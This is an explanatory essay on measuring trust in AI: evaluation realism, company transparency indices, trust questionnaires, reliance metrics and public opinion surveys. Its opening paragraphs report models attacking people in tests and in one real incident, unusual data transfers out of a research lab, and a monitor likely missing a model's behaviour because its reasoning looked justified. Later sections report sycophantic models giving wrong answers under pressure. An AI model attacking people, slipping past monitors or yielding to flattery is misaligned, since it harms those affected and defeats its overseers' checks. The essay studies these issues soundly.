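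A model can also look worse than it is when it recognises a simulation. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have attacked less often on the real internet. But this excuse has limits, because in July Mythos 5 mistakenly wrote that a real person was simulated, and attacked that person anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real.

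More realistic tests would help, and so would records of real work, where there is no test for the system to recognize. A hospital could pick past nights at random and compare the agent's log with the laboratory's results and the pager records. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI learned of the July incident from unusual data transfers that its security team noticed leaving its research systems, not from a test score. Such records reveal a failure only after it has happened, so they can supplement testing but not replace it.

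### Scoring the developers

Accountability and openness are largely traits of organisations, so some researchers score companies instead of their models. Academics at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has 100 indicators of what a company discloses, such as its training data, its model's risks and how people use the model. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored an average of 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

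The average had been 58 in 2024. Some of the sharp drop since then may reflect greater secrecy, but the researchers also changed the indicators and added companies, so the two averages do not measure quite the same thing.

Because the index scores only disclosure, a company can do well on it with an unsafe model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI development, publishes the AI Safety Index, which covers more of what companies do. A panel of outside experts grades companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and plans for controlling AI systems much more capable than today's. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to control more capable systems. The grades reflect the experts' judgement of companies' policies,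 and experts who worry less about future systems might have given different grades.

Both indices depend mainly on what companies publish or choose to tell the assessors. When a company says it monitors its models, assessors usually cannot check whether the monitoring works. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's own finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. Anthropic chose to disclose this, but a company that had an equally weak monitor and kept quiet about it, or never checked, could look safer to an outsider.

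A developer's grade is also weak evidence about a particular product. The hospital's vendor may have taken a model from a highly rated company, changed its instructions and connected it to the pager system, and the developer's score doesn't cover those changes. The index can help the hospital decide which developers' claims to take seriously, but the hospital will still have to test whether the agent pages the deputy.

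## How is a person's trust measured, and does it follow trustworthiness?

A hospital that has tested its sepsis software knows how many cases the software catches, but not whether doctors' trust in the software depends on how well it works. To find out, the hospital has to measure that trust separately, by asking the doctors or watching what they do, and see whether it changes when the software gets better or worse.

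### Asking people

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most common one in 2000 for automated systems. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system", from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. Jian's team thought of trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12.

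Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether this works for AI. They changed "system" to "AI" and had 1,485 people in the United States rate a chatbot and a self-driving car after watching a video of each. A model with separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the ratings better than a model with a single score. The two scores were related (a correlation of −0.70) but not exact opposites. Even the better model did not meet the researchers' cut-off on one of their three measures of fit, so the questionnaire could still be improved.

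A single score can hide distrust that a hospital would want to know about. Suppose one doctor gives every statement a 5 because she finds the sepsis software useful but suspects that the vendor hides its failures. A new colleague with no strong view gives every statement a 3. With the distrust ratings reversed, their averages look almost the same, at 4.2 and 3.8. Separate scores for trust and distrust would reveal the first doctor's suspicion, which is worth looking into.

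Newer questionnaires include one that Hoffman and colleagues made for AI and another with eight statements about trust in a system in a particular situation. Malle and Ullman's questionnaire separates trust in a system's performance from moral trust. Some researchers adapt the three factors of Mayer and colleagues (ability, benevolence and integrity). Many studies still use a single question or their own list of questions, which makes their results hard to compare. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of studies alter the wording of an established questionnaire, usually without checking that the altered version still measures the same thing.

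### Watching what people do

Experiments on advice usually have three steps. A person gives a first answer, sees the system's answer, and then gives a final one. If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of sepsis, the software puts it at 60%, and she changes her estimate to 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. It would be 0 if she had ignored the software and 1 if she had adopted its figure.

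The measure is undefined when the doctor and the software agree from the start. Its average can also mislead. A doctor who always moves her estimate halfway to the software's figure has an average weight of 0.5, and so does one who adopts the software's figure for half her patients and ignores it for the rest. The second doctor may be choosing carefully between good and bad advice, or she may be guessing. The average doesn't show which, because the formula doesn't include the right answer.

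For yes-or-no decisions, researchers often count how many times people agree with the system or switch to its answer. Agreement can suggest much heavier reliance than switching does, because it includes cases where the person had already reached the same answer. Suppose a doctor initially agrees with the software about 85 of 100 patients. If she switches to its answer for 5 of the other 15, her final decisions match it for 90 patients, even though she switched in only a third of the cases where they disagreed.

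Another sign of trust is that people check less. This fits the accounts of Nguyen and of Ferrario and colleagues, who say that trusting something means no longer questioning or monitoring it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who made more use of the evidence behind an AI system's advice said they relied on the system less. But people may also check less because they lack time, as when a doctor has 14 other patients to see.

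Trust games measure trust by how much money a person sends to another player. A person could play the Trust Game that Yan and colleagues gave to language models, with an AI system as the other player. But a generous person, or one who enjoys gambling, will send more to any player. Researchers can partly correct for this by having the same person bet on a lottery with similar odds. People who know that a program has no use for money may also treat the game as a lottery, and the game would then measure something closer to reliance than trust.

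### Why something has to be at stake

Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust requires the person to see a risk. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score can trust it because she knows a wrong score could lead to a default. If she already knows the answer, or a wrong one does no harm, she takes no risk by using it. An experiment that only asks people whether they trust a model with a trivial task therefore does not measure trust. It does not measure trustworthiness either, because it doesn't test the model.

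To see how often this problem arises, Jacovi and colleagues examined seven collections of language tasks that researchers commonly use to study explanations of AI. They considered whether each task took people real effort, using text length as a rough guide, and whether a mistake would matter. Only two or three of the collections met both conditions. One involved reading a clinical trial report to find out whether a treatment had worked.

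By this standard, many trust experiments measure an opinion about a system rather than trust in it. The people who watched Scharowski and colleagues' videos were in no danger from the self-driving car. Paying people for correct answers creates some risk, but usually not much. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, participants earned 12 cents for each correct answer, so a perfect score on all 16 reviews would add only €1.92 to their basic pay of €5.83.

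Stakes can also change the results. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice. They report that people are less likely to accept wrong advice when a mistake would have consequences for them, such as sending an unprofessional email to their boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. The participants were novices in 20 of the experiments, and the AI system was simulated in 7. A hospital should therefore be cautious about applying percentages from such experiments to doctors on a ward.

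### Why answers and actions differ

People who say they rely on a system tend to follow its advice, but the link is moderate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the correlation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar gap in a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, in which information about an expert system made people's confidence in it more accurate but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice.

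There are good reasons for the gap between the trust people report and how they act. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice because it seems the best option available. A doctor who trusts the sepsis software in general may reject an alert because she knows that this patient has just run up the stairs. Her confidence in her own judgement also affects whether she follows the software. Questionnaires usually come at the end of a session and cover the system as a whole, whereas she decides about one patient at a time.

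A person's trust also depends on what she would be trusting the AI to do. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people choose among three AI advisers for everyday moral dilemmas. People refused all three advisers 12% of the time when asked which to consult about a new task, and 38% of the time when asked which could act on their behalf. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that a hospital should not treat doctors' willingness to read an agent's advice as permission to let the agent act.

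### Telling good advice from bad

A doctor who follows every alert shows a lot of reliance, but this is only a good thing when the alerts are right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two rates, which they calculate only from cases where the person and the system first disagree:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the number of times the person switched to the system's correct answer, divided by the number of cases in which the person was wrong and the system was right.
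- **Relative self-reliance** is the number of times the person kept a correct answer, divided by the number of cases in which the person was right and the system was wrong.

Suppose the doctor and the software disagree about 60 patients. The software is right about 40 of them, and she switches to its answer for 30 of those, so her relative AI reliance is 30/40 = 0.75. She was right about the other 20 and keeps her own answer for 8, so her relative self-reliance is 8/20 = 0.40. She therefore switches 75% of the time when the software is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If she had switched for the same total of 42 patients, but chosen at random, we would expect rates of 0.70 and 0.30. She relies heavily on the software and is only slightly better than chance at telling when she should.

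She gets the right answer for 38 of the 60 patients, but would have got it for 40 by following the software every time. Using some judgement is therefore not automatically better than using none. This doesn't mean doctors should always follow the software, because one kind of mistake may be much worse than the other, and a doctor who always follows it will keep doing so after a bad update.

Researchers disagree about which cases count as overreliance. Suppose the doctor wrongly judges that a patient is well, and the software gives the same wrong answer. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, this is overreliance because she accepted wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case because she would have made the same mistake alone. Ten of the 22 experiments used the first approach and ten used the second, so two studies can report different amounts of overreliance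 for identical behaviour.

Schemmer and colleagues' rates also require the answer each person gave before seeing the advice. This is easy to get in an experiment but harder on a hospital ward, where an alert may be the first thing a doctor hears about a patient that night. Having to commit to an answer first may also change how much attention people pay to the advice.

### Does trust change when the system does?

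None of these measures shows what caused the trust. To find out whether trust is warranted, meaning that the system's trustworthiness caused it, Jacovi and colleagues suggest an experiment with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how good the system really is, for instance by handicapping it or by replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

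A hospital could test how much of its doctors' trust in sepsis-detection software is warranted by changing how well the software detects sepsis and measuring how much their trust changes. The more it changes, the more of it was warranted. The hospital could use old patient records so that nobody is harmed. Suppose doctors follow 80% of the software's advice when it detects 86% of cases, and 78% when the hospital substitutes a version that detects only 50%. Then almost none of their trust depended on how well the software detects sepsis.

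The hospital would have to give the doctors a fair chance to notice the change. If they never learn which patients had sepsis, even sensible doctors will trust the software as much as before. The hospital would also need a comparison group that keeps the old version, because trust can change with practice. A large change in trust can also be an overreaction, as when doctors abandon good software after one dramatic mistake.

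Scharowski and colleagues ran an experiment close to such a test, but it compared ratings of good and bad systems instead of changing one system. The bad chatbot got basic facts wrong, such as claiming that the sky is brown, and the bad car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian. Whether people saw a good or a bad system accounted for about 45% of the variation in their trust scores, which is a very large effect. People's trust can therefore follow quality when failures are obvious.

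Most mistakes by language models are harder to spot. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. People's estimates had an AUC (the measure used for Epic's sepsis model) of only about 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities, which users do not normally see, scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about mistakes that the explanations did not convey. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are now old. Newer models' explanations may be better or simply more persuasive.

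### What makes people trust more without judging better

**Explanations.** In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used-car prices were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw a written explanation, the system's separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, or both.

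| What people saw | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Made the right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Recommendation and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Recommendation and explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Recommendation, separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

When people were given more information, they followed the advice more often but hardly got better at telling when it was right. They followed correct advice 12 percentage points more often than wrong advice when they saw only the recommendation, and about 13 points more often when they saw all the information. Explanations improved decisions slightly because people followed the advice more often and it was usually right. If it had usually been wrong, the same change would have made their decisions worse.

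When the separate verdicts agreed, they affected people. Participants seem to have taken agreement as a sign that the system was right, though the researchers had chosen the listings so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Disagreement, which might have made people more careful, did not change their decisions.

Schemmer and colleagues got a somewhat better result in 2023 with the hotel reviews. They asked 200 people to judge whether reviews were fake, and showed half of them the words that had most influenced the AI system's verdict. People who saw these highlights switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time, compared with 29.6% for those who didn't, a statistically borderline increase. They held firm against wrong advice about as often, at 69.5% compared with 71.9%. Average trust ratings were also about the same, at 4.40 with the highlights and 4.45 without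 them, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

In Schemmer and colleagues' study, people without highlights switched to the system's answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. Because these rates are so close, people seem mostly to have been reluctant to switch at all, though Schemmer and colleagues take how often they kept their own answers as evidence that they could recognise wrong advice. With highlights, the rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, which does look like a small improvement in judgement.

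*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who got no explanation, though they were better at accepting correct advice than people who saw explanations that listed important features. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), explanations had not led people to rely on AI appropriately in most experiments up to then.

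**Length and confident wording.** In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the models' explanations were and how sure they sounded. People believed an answer more when it began "I am sure" than when it began "I am not sure", which is reasonable if the wording reflects how likely the answer is to be right. They also believed longer explanations more than short ones, though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A vendor could therefore raise doctors' confidence in its software just by making the messages longer.

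**Human-like manner.** The evidence here is weaker. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post. People who saw the assistant as more like a person also rated it as more benevolent, but not reliably as more able or honest, once the researchers allowed for how intelligent it seemed. This is only a correlation, so people who already liked the assistant may have been quicker to see it as human. The features the researchers did vary, the number of functions on display and a short rationale, had no reliable effect on trust. The paper also cites earlier research suggesting that human-like design can make trust fall less when reliability drops. If so, a human-like system would do badly on the three-step test, because people would go on trusting it after it got worse.

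**Agreement and flattery.** In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used instructions to give one language model three different personalities, and compared these with the default model, which had no special instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and the other two were told to agree with users to different degrees. All four versions did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions, but when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most agreeable 8.7%.

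The researchers then had 200 people each talk to one of the versions about policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become the standard. On a five-point scale, people's trust averaged 3.73 for the objective version and 4.26 for the default. They also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying. In a separate study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between versions.

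So people put less trust in the version that best resisted pressure. This does not prove that they preferred wrong answers, because the researchers measured accuracy on one task and trust on another, and the policy questions had no agreed answers. The objective version may also have seemed cold. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of what it said from the effect of how it said it.

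The two flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the default. This seems to conflict with *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), in which people who had used a flattering model trusted its abilities and morals more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. The difference may be because the default in Naveed and Fain's study already agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time on tests where 50% would be neutral, leaving little room for more flattery to raise scores.

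However, people do not always want agreement. In Park and colleagues' study, each person saw three advisers whose replies the researchers matched to that person's values in different ways. When asked whom they would consult, people most often chose the adviser that reasoned from values they cared about but recommended the opposite decision. It got 40% of the choices, more than the adviser that shared both their values and their decision. An assistant might therefore be able to disagree with people without losing their trust if it shows that it understands what matters to them.

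### Trusting too little

People make the opposite mistake, undertrust, when they reject correct advice. In the used-car experiment, people rejected the advice 30.5% of the time, and about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. Even the group with the most information made the right decision only 66.9% of the time, while always following the advice would have made them right 75% of the time. Participants in the hotel experiment ignored correct advice more often.

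Researchers have worried about undertrust for as long as they have worried about overreliance. Mehrotra and colleagues' 2023 review describes how researchers in the 1980s blamed several accidents partly on operators who did not rely on correct information from their control systems. Raees and Papangelis list a poor first impression of a system among the conditions that made people's reliance less appropriate.

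Telling people how reliable a system is may help. The same 2023 review reports a 2008 study of a device for identifying friendly and enemy forces, in which people who knew the device's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than people who did not. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) suggests the more flexible remedy of explaining a recommendation only when the user's trust is low. The idea is that an explanation can persuade a sceptical user to accept good advice, and that a sceptical user is also more likely to read the explanation critically. The system would first have to work out how much the user trusts it, which brings back all the problems of measuring trust.

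### What has helped people judge better

The approach with the clearest reason to work is to match a system's wording to its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues selected cases in which a model's wording happened to do this, such as an "I am not sure" for an answer to which it gave a low probability. In those cases, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the researchers selected the cases afterwards, so they did not test a system that always worked this way. People's own answers did not improve either, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer when they doubted the model, whereas a doctor who doubts an alert can examine the patient.

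Methods that make people think before accepting advice have also done well. Some are called cognitive forcing, and a simple example is having users decide for themselves before they see the system's answer. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the successful methods, while Mishra and colleagues note that it requires more effort from users. The extra effort matters in a hospital, where staff may look for ways around anything that slows them down.

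Results for other methods are less consistent. Raees and Papangelis count second opinions as a success, but Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which people relied less on the AI system, whether it was right or wrong, when a second opinion disagreed with it. Raees and Papangelis also say that showing a system's uncertainty has no effect, which fits poorly with Steyvers and colleagues' findings. Each of these conclusions rests on only one or two experiments, so a hospital would be wise to test a method on its own staff before adopting it.

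One such test would also provide the missing measurements. For a random sample of patients who are not in immediate danger, the hospital could have doctors record whether they suspect sepsis before the software shows its answer. This would encourage them to think first, and the hospital could use their initial judgements to calculate how often they switch to the software's answer when it is right and keep their own when it is wrong. If the vendor then releases an update that performs worse on older patients, the hospital can see whether doctors start to keep their own judgement more often for those patients.

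## What do surveys of public trust in AI show?

Public trust in AI is harder to study than trust in a single system. A hospital can find out whether its doctors trust its sepsis software by watching what they do with its alerts, but most people who answer a survey about AI have no particular system in mind. They judge a category that includes chatbots, hospital software and weapons, and they know most of it through the news, the companies that sell it and politicians' statements about controlling it. Someone can therefore, without contradicting herself, be happy with the chatbot she uses every day and tell a pollster that she doesn't trust AI.

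People don't always know when they are using AI, either. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 60% said they read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did.

### Trust through institutions

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) argue that theories of how people trust products do not explain the public's trust in AI, because "the general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI." Many AI researchers have adopted the model of Mayer and colleagues, in which a person forms a belief about the other party, decides to accept a risk and then acts. Knowles and Richards think the public has trouble at every stage. Most people lack the expertise to judge one system, let alone all the systems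 that affect them, and they cannot weigh risks they do not understand. They also rarely get to choose, so they cannot respond to a bad system by refusing it, just as the elderly man with the chest infection could not reject the sepsis software.

What the public can trust or distrust, on this account, is "AI-as-an-institution". By this Knowles and Richards do not mean the companies. They mean the rules that companies have to follow and the resources for enforcing them. Most of us trust medicines in this way, without knowing how anyone tested them. Knowles and Richards take from the sociologist Anthony Giddens the idea that an institution has three kinds of structure:

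- **Signification** is a set of signs that people know how to read, as they read a white coat as the sign of a doctor. AI has few such signs, because "trustworthy" on a product's label could mean many things.
- **Legitimation** is a set of norms, along with visible penalties for breaking them.
- **Domination** is power. Somebody must have the authority and the means to inspect a system and stop it.

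People stop believing in an institution's norms if nobody faces consequences for breaking them. They judge whether the norms are upheld mainly by watching the institution's representatives, whose trust-building conduct sociologists call "facework". A regulator that announces it has withdrawn a harmful system gives people a reason to trust the remaining systems, but a company that quietly drops the system or certifies itself does not.

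Knowles and Richards propose that developers document their systems for outside auditors, who would build up a body of published decisions much like case law. They do not expect explanations of how an algorithm works to help the public. They think such explanations may even reduce trust, by implying that each person has to check the algorithm alone.

This describes the patient's position well, but it has two weaknesses. People respond to the enforcement they can see, so a regulator that publicizes its work well but inspects poorly could win trust it had not earned. And the claim that the public are not users was more accurate in 2021 than it is now, when about half of American adults use chatbots. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) studied trust and distrust in 197,618 Reddit posts from 2022 to 2025 and found that personal experience was the reason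 people gave most often. People who post about AI on Reddit are not typical of the public, but chatbot users can evidently judge both the tools they have tried and the bodies that regulate them.

McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025), in *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, look beyond regulators. Because generative AI can imitate human communication and add to what a society believes, they think policymakers should treat it as a participant in social life, and not only as a product to regulate. Public trust in it then depends partly on politicians, news organisations, universities and government bodies that have no role in building it. Suppose a politician dismisses a genuine recording as an AI fake. People may come to trust AI less, and the news less too, although no developer has done anything. (Unlike Song's network account, this one is about where the public's trust comes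 from, not whether a system deserves it.)

The approach explains how public trust can change while the technology stays the same. Its policy advice is less convincing. McIntyre and colleagues conclude that policymakers must first combat "post-truth" politics and restore trust in democratic institutions, but patients need safe sepsis software much sooner than that could happen.

### What pollsters ask

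Survey questions about "trust in AI" cover at least four attitudes.

Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne ran the largest international study of public trust in AI with the accounting firm KPMG, covering more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. They treated trust as a willingness to depend on AI systems, which is close to Mayer and colleagues' definition.

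**Belief in accuracy.** YouGov's *Which do you think is more likely to be better at accurately* (2026) asked Britons in November 2026 whether human specialists or an AI program would do better at finding early breast cancer on a scan.

**Confidence in companies and their leaders.** YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026) asked Americans that question in November. In September, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI) companies* (2026) asked more specifically about companies' ability to control their models and prevent people from using them to hack confidential data.

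**Confidence in government to regulate.** Pew asks about regulating AI "effectively", while other pollsters ask about regulating it "properly" or "responsibly".

A woman could believe that an AI program reads scans better than a specialist does but still want a specialist to look at hers. She could also think poorly of the company's chief executive and have some faith in the regulator. Surveys that each measured one of these attitudes would record different levels of trust, and all of them would be accurate.

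Some of these questions leave out part of Hardin's formula, "A trusts B to do X". The question about AI leaders specifies B but not X, so one person may answer by thinking about whether the leaders tell the truth, and another about whether they can run a company. By contrast, YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026) specified both B, a chatbot run by the federal government, and X, answering questions about government services.

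The results below come from several other surveys, including a February 2026 YouGov poll for *The Economist* (YouGov, 2026); Pew's June survey of 3,488 Americans, described in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026); and a Fox News poll in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last row uses figures that AI News took from Stanford University's annual AI Index.

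| What people judged | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Americans, February 2026 (YouGov) | 35% trust it a fair amount or more, 58% not much or not at all |
| Relying on AI systems | People in 47 countries, 2024–25 (Gillespie and colleagues) | 46% willing to trust them |
| AI for healthcare tasks such as diagnosis and treatment | Americans, June 2026 (Yam and colleagues) | 30% comfortable, 60% uncomfortable |
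| US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | Americans, February 2026 (Gottfried and colleagues) | 59% have little or no confidence |
| US government, to regulate AI effectively | Americans, February 2026 (Gottfried and colleagues) | 67% have little or no confidence |
| Federal government, to regulate AI properly | US voters, January 2026 (RealClearPolling) | 36% confident |
| Their own government, to regulate AI responsibly | People in many countries (AI News) | 31% trust it in the US, 54% on average |

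The samples and dates differ, so wording does not explain every gap. But Pew asked the same people about companies and the government in the same week, and the share who lacked confidence was 8 percentage points higher for the government. A newspaper could report either figure as "distrust in AI". The three questions about regulation got similar answers in the United States, where about a third of people have confidence in the government to regulate AI, whether the question uses "effectively", "properly" or "responsibly".

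Public trust in AI depends a great deal on the task and on whether a person stays in charge. Yam and colleagues found that Americans were most open to AI translating for patients, either alone or with human review, and least open to AI deciding health insurance claims. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 *Generative AI and News Report*, a survey of six countries, only 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by humans.

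Some results are also hard to interpret without a comparison. Three in five Britons have an unfavourable view of AI companies, according to Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Disliking a company is also not quite the same as distrusting it. People may dislike a firm for using too much electricity but still expect it to keep its promises.

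### The mood in late 2026

Pew surveyed 5,273 US adults from 12 to 18 October 2026. Park (2026) reports in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* that more people than before worried that AI was moving too fast. The share expecting AI to harm the environment and school education over the next 20 years also rose sharply, and young adults drove much of that rise.

The survey is large, and Pew recruits people by post from a random sample of addresses, which avoids the bias of polls that anyone can join. According to Park's *Methodology* (2026), 88% of the panel members it invited took part, and the margin of sampling error was 1.5 percentage points. However, the cumulative response rate, which also counts everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it, was only 3%. Pollsters can adjust for having too few young people or men among those who respond, but it is harder to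 adjust for an unwillingness to answer surveys. People who distrust institutions may well be less willing to answer, in which case the true level of distrust could be somewhat higher than the published one.

Eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and people had little confidence in either political party to manage it (*64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, Fortune, 2026). About half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in August, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026).

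None of these questions is strictly about trust. A person can be alarmed by the pace of AI because she fully trusts companies' claims about what it will soon be able to do. Concern makes distrust more likely, but the answers to these questions don't justify headlines that equate the two.

### More use, little trust

Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the share of Americans who use AI tools "often" rose from 17% in autumn 2025 to 24% by August 2026. In Pew's surveys, the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. The question changed from whether people had *ever used* a chatbot to whether they *ever use* one, but the increase is too large to dismiss. Over the same two years, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 62% to 67%, while the corresponding figure for companies stayed at 59%. Gillespie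 and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 17 countries they had also studied before ChatGPT's release, where people had become less trusting as more of them used AI.

Many Americans use AI without trusting it much. In YouGov's February poll, 63% of Americans had used AI and 35% trusted it at least a fair amount. Even if everyone who trusted AI had used it, 63 − 35 = 28% of Americans would have used it without trusting it that much. That is more than four in ten users, and the share is higher if anyone trusts AI without having tried it.

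The distinction between trust and reliance largely explains why people use AI they doubt. People can rely on something they have doubts about if it is useful and they can check it, or if little depends on it. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Across 32 countries, 62% of workers told Ipsos that AI had saved them time in the past year. Someone who reads a chatbot's draft of a letter before sending it needs very little trust. Relying on chatbots without trusting them works less well for the 20% of American adults who get medical advice from them, since many cannot check what they are told.

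People sometimes have little choice about using AI. An employer may build it into software its staff have to use, and a search engine puts an AI summary above the results whether or not the user asked for one. Knowles and Richards would expect distrust to have little effect on use in these cases.

People may also be judging different things when they use AI and when they answer a survey. They use a chatbot for today's task, but Pew asks about society over the next 20 years. In its February survey, 16% of adults expected AI's effect on society to be positive and 40% expected it to be negative. They were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 23% expecting a positive effect and 31% a negative one. The contrast between use and expectations is clearest among young adults. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of those under 30 expect AI to harm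 society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Young adults also have longer careers ahead of them, and jobs are one of their main worries.

Public confidence in AI fell between 2024 and 2026 while AI systems became far more capable, so public trust does not follow capability. It may still follow trustworthiness, because a system can become more capable and less trustworthy at the same time, for example if it gets better at finding personal data and no better at protecting it. Seven in ten Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure. The fall in confidence could therefore be a mistake about the technology or a sensible judgement of what companies will do with it, and the trend alone is not enough to tell which.

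Party politics offers a better test. Between Pew's two surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one.

| Little or no confidence in... | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Republicans and Democrats were judging the same government and moved in opposite directions. If both groups wanted the same thing from regulation, at least one was responding to something other than how well the government regulates AI, most obviously who was in charge. But they may want different things, and someone who wants strict rules and someone who wants few can understand a policy equally well and still disagree about whether it is effective. In the company figures, the overall 59% did not change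 while the two parties moved apart, so relying on averages is risky here.

### The same models, different countries

Trust in AI varies by country. In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, India and Nigeria rank highest both in trust in AI and in the share of workers who deliberately use it, while Germany, the Czech Republic and Slovakia are low on both. Gillespie and colleagues found that about three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with about two in five in advanced ones.

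People tend to use AI more in countries where they trust it more, but in the United States use has grown without a rise in trust. Both can be true if something else, such as optimism about the economy, raises trust and use together in some countries. The surveys therefore don't show that raising trust would raise use, or the reverse.

The same model is probably not equally trustworthy everywhere, so differences this large don't necessarily mean that public trust depends mostly on something other than the model. On the contract account, trustworthiness depends on the context, and a chatbot may answer better in English than in Yoruba. People also encounter AI through local systems. Someone whose bank uses AI to refuse loans and someone whose clinic uses it to read X-rays may both be right about what they have seen.

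People also differ in how much they can gain from AI. Diagnostic software that is equally accurate for everyone offers more to a person with no specialist within a day's travel than to a person with one nearby. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) discusses earlier studies in South Africa and Mozambique, which found people optimistic about AI despite its risks, partly because they hoped it would ease severe problems in local administration and infrastructure. That is a good reason to use AI, but less clearly a reason to trust it, because people's need for AI doesn't affect how well it works.

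Knowles and Richards would favour trust in government as the explanation, and some evidence fits. According to AI News, 81% of people in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, and Southeast Asian countries are also among the most optimistic about AI. The United States has the lowest trust in government regulation of AI of any country surveyed. But people who trust their government in general will probably say they trust it with AI, whatever it does about AI.

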